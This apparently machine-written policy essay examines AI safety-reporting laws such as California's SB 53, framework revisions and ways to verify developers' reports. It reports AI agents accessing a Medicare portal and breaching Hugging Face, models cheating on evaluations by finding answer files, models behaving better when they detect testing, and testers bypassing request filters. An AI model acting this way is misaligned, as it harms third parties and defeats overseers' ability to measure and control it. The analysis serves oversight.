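For a regulator, the wording of the frameworks matters more than the totals. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If the hypothetical developer wrote "We may test cyber abilities without safeguards", it could skip the test that produced "12 of 40" and still keep its promise.

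The study graded documents, so a company that tests carefully but writes little would score badly. A company can also write a commitment and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where companies usually publish them. The grades also predate SB 53, so they cannot show whether the law improved anything.

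The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic study, measures how much companies publish about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average was 37 in 2023, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

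The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both the criteria and the companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* reports that seven of the 13 companies submitted reports about themselves and the research team wrote the other six. xAI was new to the index, and without it the average would have been about 42. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, which the new criteria might explain but new entrants cannot. The index also covers much more than dangerous abilities, including training data and computing power, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluation results.

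Exame adds that signatories to the EU's code of practice tended to score slightly higher. Companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign, so this does not show that the code made them more open.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, shows how little a company may publish when a law does not specify the level of detail. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) looked at the first documents that companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, posted under the law. OpenAI's short document included the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data", and Google covered all its generative AI services in one brief statement. A court might accept these as the "high-level summary" the law requires, but a customer would learn very little from them. SB 53 does not define the summaries of risk assessments it requires either.

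### Compliance in SB 53's first year

No published study appears to have compared developers' SB 53 reports with the tests behind them. The closest is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examined twelve revisions to companies' frameworks and found that the companies gave some explanation for eight. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

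In those eight revisions, the companies made 392 material changes to their commitments, such as changing a threshold or weakening a promise. Someone who read only the explanations could not have identified 252 of them, or 64%. For 134 of the 252, the company mentioned the general type of commitment but not how it had changed, and it did not mention the other 118 at all. Google DeepMind, for example, had described one danger threshold as AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. It dropped the "2x" in the new version, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

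Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were less likely to identify changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one. They did not identify 60% of changes in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. With so few revisions, the increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

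These percentages are uncertain because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the changes, and no other person coded them independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, they put the unidentified share at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample. A weaker commitment may also be a sensible correction, but an auditor or attorney general who reads only the current framework will not notice that the company committed to more in an earlier version. Zhu would require companies to list every material change and its direction. This improvement looks easy to make, since Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy for most of its revisions.

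The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026 and also depended on the wording of the company's framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this level required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

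OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed the model lacked that ability. But it admitted that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

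OpenAI's reading may be correct, but a developer has a large advantage over the state if it writes an ambiguous promise and interprets it after testing the model. The attorney general would need OpenAI's substitute tests, their results and the cut-off it used. A one-paragraph summary could leave these out.

The Hugging Face breach led to further allegations in August, when the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) said that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. California then opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, while also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general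 subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

California's November complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company answered the state with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state also says it cannot tell the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been open enough (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, told the affected organisations, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has tested either account. If the state is right, even a regulator with subpoena power may wait many weeks for useful records.

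### How an accurate score can mislead

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. If a law required extra safeguards above 40 hours, whether they applied to this model would depend on the scoring method.

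Suppose the hypothetical developer's model cheated on four of the 12 tasks it completed, for instance by finding the answer file instead of carrying out the attack.

| How the developer treats the four tasks | Score it reports |
|---|---|
| As successes | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| As failures | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Leaves them out | 8 of 36 (22%) |

A reasonable evaluator could defend any of these rules. There is good reason to count the four tasks as failures, because the model did not do what they were meant to measure. But a model that gets around the rules of a test may also get around a company's defences, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so a regulator could learn more from these four tasks than from the other eight. A report should therefore state separately how many tasks the model cheated on and describe what it did.

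The scoring rule also affects some models much more than others. In Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Claude models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report. These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios and will differ on other tests. But a regulator that compared two models' scores without knowing how each developer had treated cheating could easily rank them in the wrong order.

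A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a regulator who sees only a summary cannot tell whether a reassuring result would hold once the model is deployed.

### How late a report can be

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access.

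At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI learned of the access. If it found out on August 1, it took 40 days to report, and if it found out on August 31, it took ten. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have required the report seven to 37 days earlier. California's 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because if OpenAI learned of the access on August 31, it would have had until September 15.

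A state deadline would not have guaranteed that Australian officials would be told, since these laws send reports to state offices and cover only critical safety incidents. A shorter deadline would also not have helped OpenAI discover the access sooner, which took weeks. If OpenAI had noticed the access within three days and reported it immediately, Australian officials would have known by June 21, before the Hugging Face breach in July. To provide that kind of warning, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests and log what the agents do outside the company.

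### Why a developer might test less

Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. Suppose a developer expects to gain b from a test, mostly by finding problems before they cause harm, and the test costs t. Without a reporting duty, running the test makes financial sense if b > t.

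Now suppose the developer must report the result. With probability p, the test finds something alarming, and reporting that would cost the developer c through delays, lawsuits and lost customers. The test is worth running only if b > t + pc.

With invented figures of $3 million for b, $1 million for t, 30% for p and $10 million for c, the developer gains $2 million from testing if it can keep the result to itself. If it must report the result, it loses $1 million on average. The reporting duty therefore gives the developer a reason to skip a test it would otherwise have run, which would leave the regulator with no result.

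Companies have other reasons to test, including staff who care about safety and the risk of a much larger lawsuit if an untested model causes harm. No study seems to have shown that a reporting law led a developer to test less. Zhu's finding that companies often weaken their commitments is consistent with that effect, but they could have done so for many other reasons. The incentive to test less is still strong enough that legislators should not assume companies will ignore it.

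The most direct response is to make some tests compulsory. In the example, the fine for skipping the test would have to average more than $1 million, counting the times the company isn't caught. California caps fines at $1 million, so a single fine would not be enough even if the state were certain to catch the company. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million, so even a 1% chance of the maximum would be enough. A duty to test also has to specify a minimum effort, such as how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. Otherwise a developer could comply by running a test too weak to find anything.

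According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and other evaluation organisations have argued that regular reports avoid the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. Regular reports could also make missing tests visible if the law required a report even when the developer had nothing to summarise. Regulators would then have reason to question a developer that reported no cyber tests for three quarters in a row.

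A law can also make honest reporting less costly, for example by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, as Arnold and Llerena propose. If this halved c in the example to $5 million, the test would again be worth running, with a gain of $500,000. But a regulator cannot follow up with a company it cannot identify, so anonymous reports suit common, minor failures better than serious ones.

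A law could reduce penalties for companies that promptly report serious failures, while leaving them liable for any harm. The US aviation regulator already waives some penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out for an industry-wide problem shows why such protection might matter, although the state could answer that it is suing over how OpenAI ran its tests. Companies that report late or conceal some of their findings should not get this protection. Employees who report need protection too, because they may be the only people outside management who know about a missing test.

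### What a useful report on internal models would contain

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside the company can. SB 53 requires summaries of risk from internal use but does not say what they should cover. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed what developers should report. They focus on models whose work shapes the developer's own research or systems, such as writing training code or testing other models. Their proposed report covers what these models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply, and who oversees their use.

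They would start with four questions, which they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the models on sale?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

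The last question cannot be answered with a test score. If a model writes most of the changes to the code that trains its successor and people check 5% of them, a flaw could spread to the next model before anyone notices. A regulator could also track the percentage of changes checked from quarter to quarter.

The question about abilities is weaker because Charnock and colleagues ask for the differences only "broadly". The hypothetical developer could write "somewhat stronger at cyber tasks" and leave out "12 of 40". The full list from Charnock and colleagues is better because it includes scores on public tests of AI research ability, how long models work without human direction, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors. The confidential version should add the scores on dangerous abilities and how the company treated cheating.

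They prefer a separate, regular report to a new section in a release's system card, because a system card could miss internal work unrelated to the released model. They also relay a proposal that a report's length should depend on how much has changed. A large jump in ability would require a full account, while a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation that the earlier safety argument still holds. This would save work, but it would give the developer another chance to decide that nothing important has changed.

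The paper drew its questions from published research and from what companies already disclose. It did not ask a regulator to use the resulting report, so its choice of these four questions remains a judgement. The paper acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead because a written report could be used against them later. That deterrent depends on someone being likely to discover the truth.

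### Four ways to check a report

| Who checks | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | A promised test that the company skipped, or a result missing from the report | A danger that the company never promised to test for |
| Outside evaluators embedded in the company | Weak monitoring, and risky behaviour by unreleased models | Anything the company keeps out of their reach |
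| Government testers | A wrong score, or an ability the company did not find | Past incidents, and models they cannot access |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment, or pressure to soften a conclusion | Problems that no employee has noticed |

There is little evidence yet on compulsory audits of frontier developers, since those in Illinois do not start until 2028. Zhu's study suggests that auditors should compare a company's current framework with earlier versions, or they will treat every weakened promise as the company's normal standard. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, including by having enough qualified people to do the work.

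Embedded evaluators have produced some results. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR later assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. An ordinary customer could not have done either job. But the companies agreed to this work, and a company with something to hide could refuse. Three weeks of work on part of one company's system is also weak evidence of how often evaluators would find such problems elsewhere.

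Government testers have also found faults that developers had missed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI non-public versions of the filters that screen users' requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways around them, including requests written in code and "universal" prompts that work on many kinds of forbidden question. The companies then strengthened the filters. This is probably the best evidence that outside testing improves safety, though it concerns safeguards rather than the accuracy of reports. The European Commission can now demand comparable access, but British and American testers still need the developers' consent.

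A government test is the most direct way to check a score. If officials ran the same 40 tasks with the safeguards off and the model completed many more, a developer that had reported only "3 of 40" would have to explain the difference. Officials would have to use the same model version, tools and scoring rules, because a difference in method might make an honest developer look dishonest.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no scheduled check would look for. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* quotes press reports in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. It also cites earlier tests in which the monitoring systems had been disconnected. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI may dispute their accounts, but the states could use those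 accounts to decide what to ask.

Whistleblowers can report only what they know. In the Medicare case, a whistleblower could not have helped until someone at OpenAI had noticed the access. In the invented case, an engineer who had seen the "12 of 40" result could tell the attorney general which test to ask about, when it was run, and on which version of the model. The company would then find it much harder to answer the demand with blog posts.
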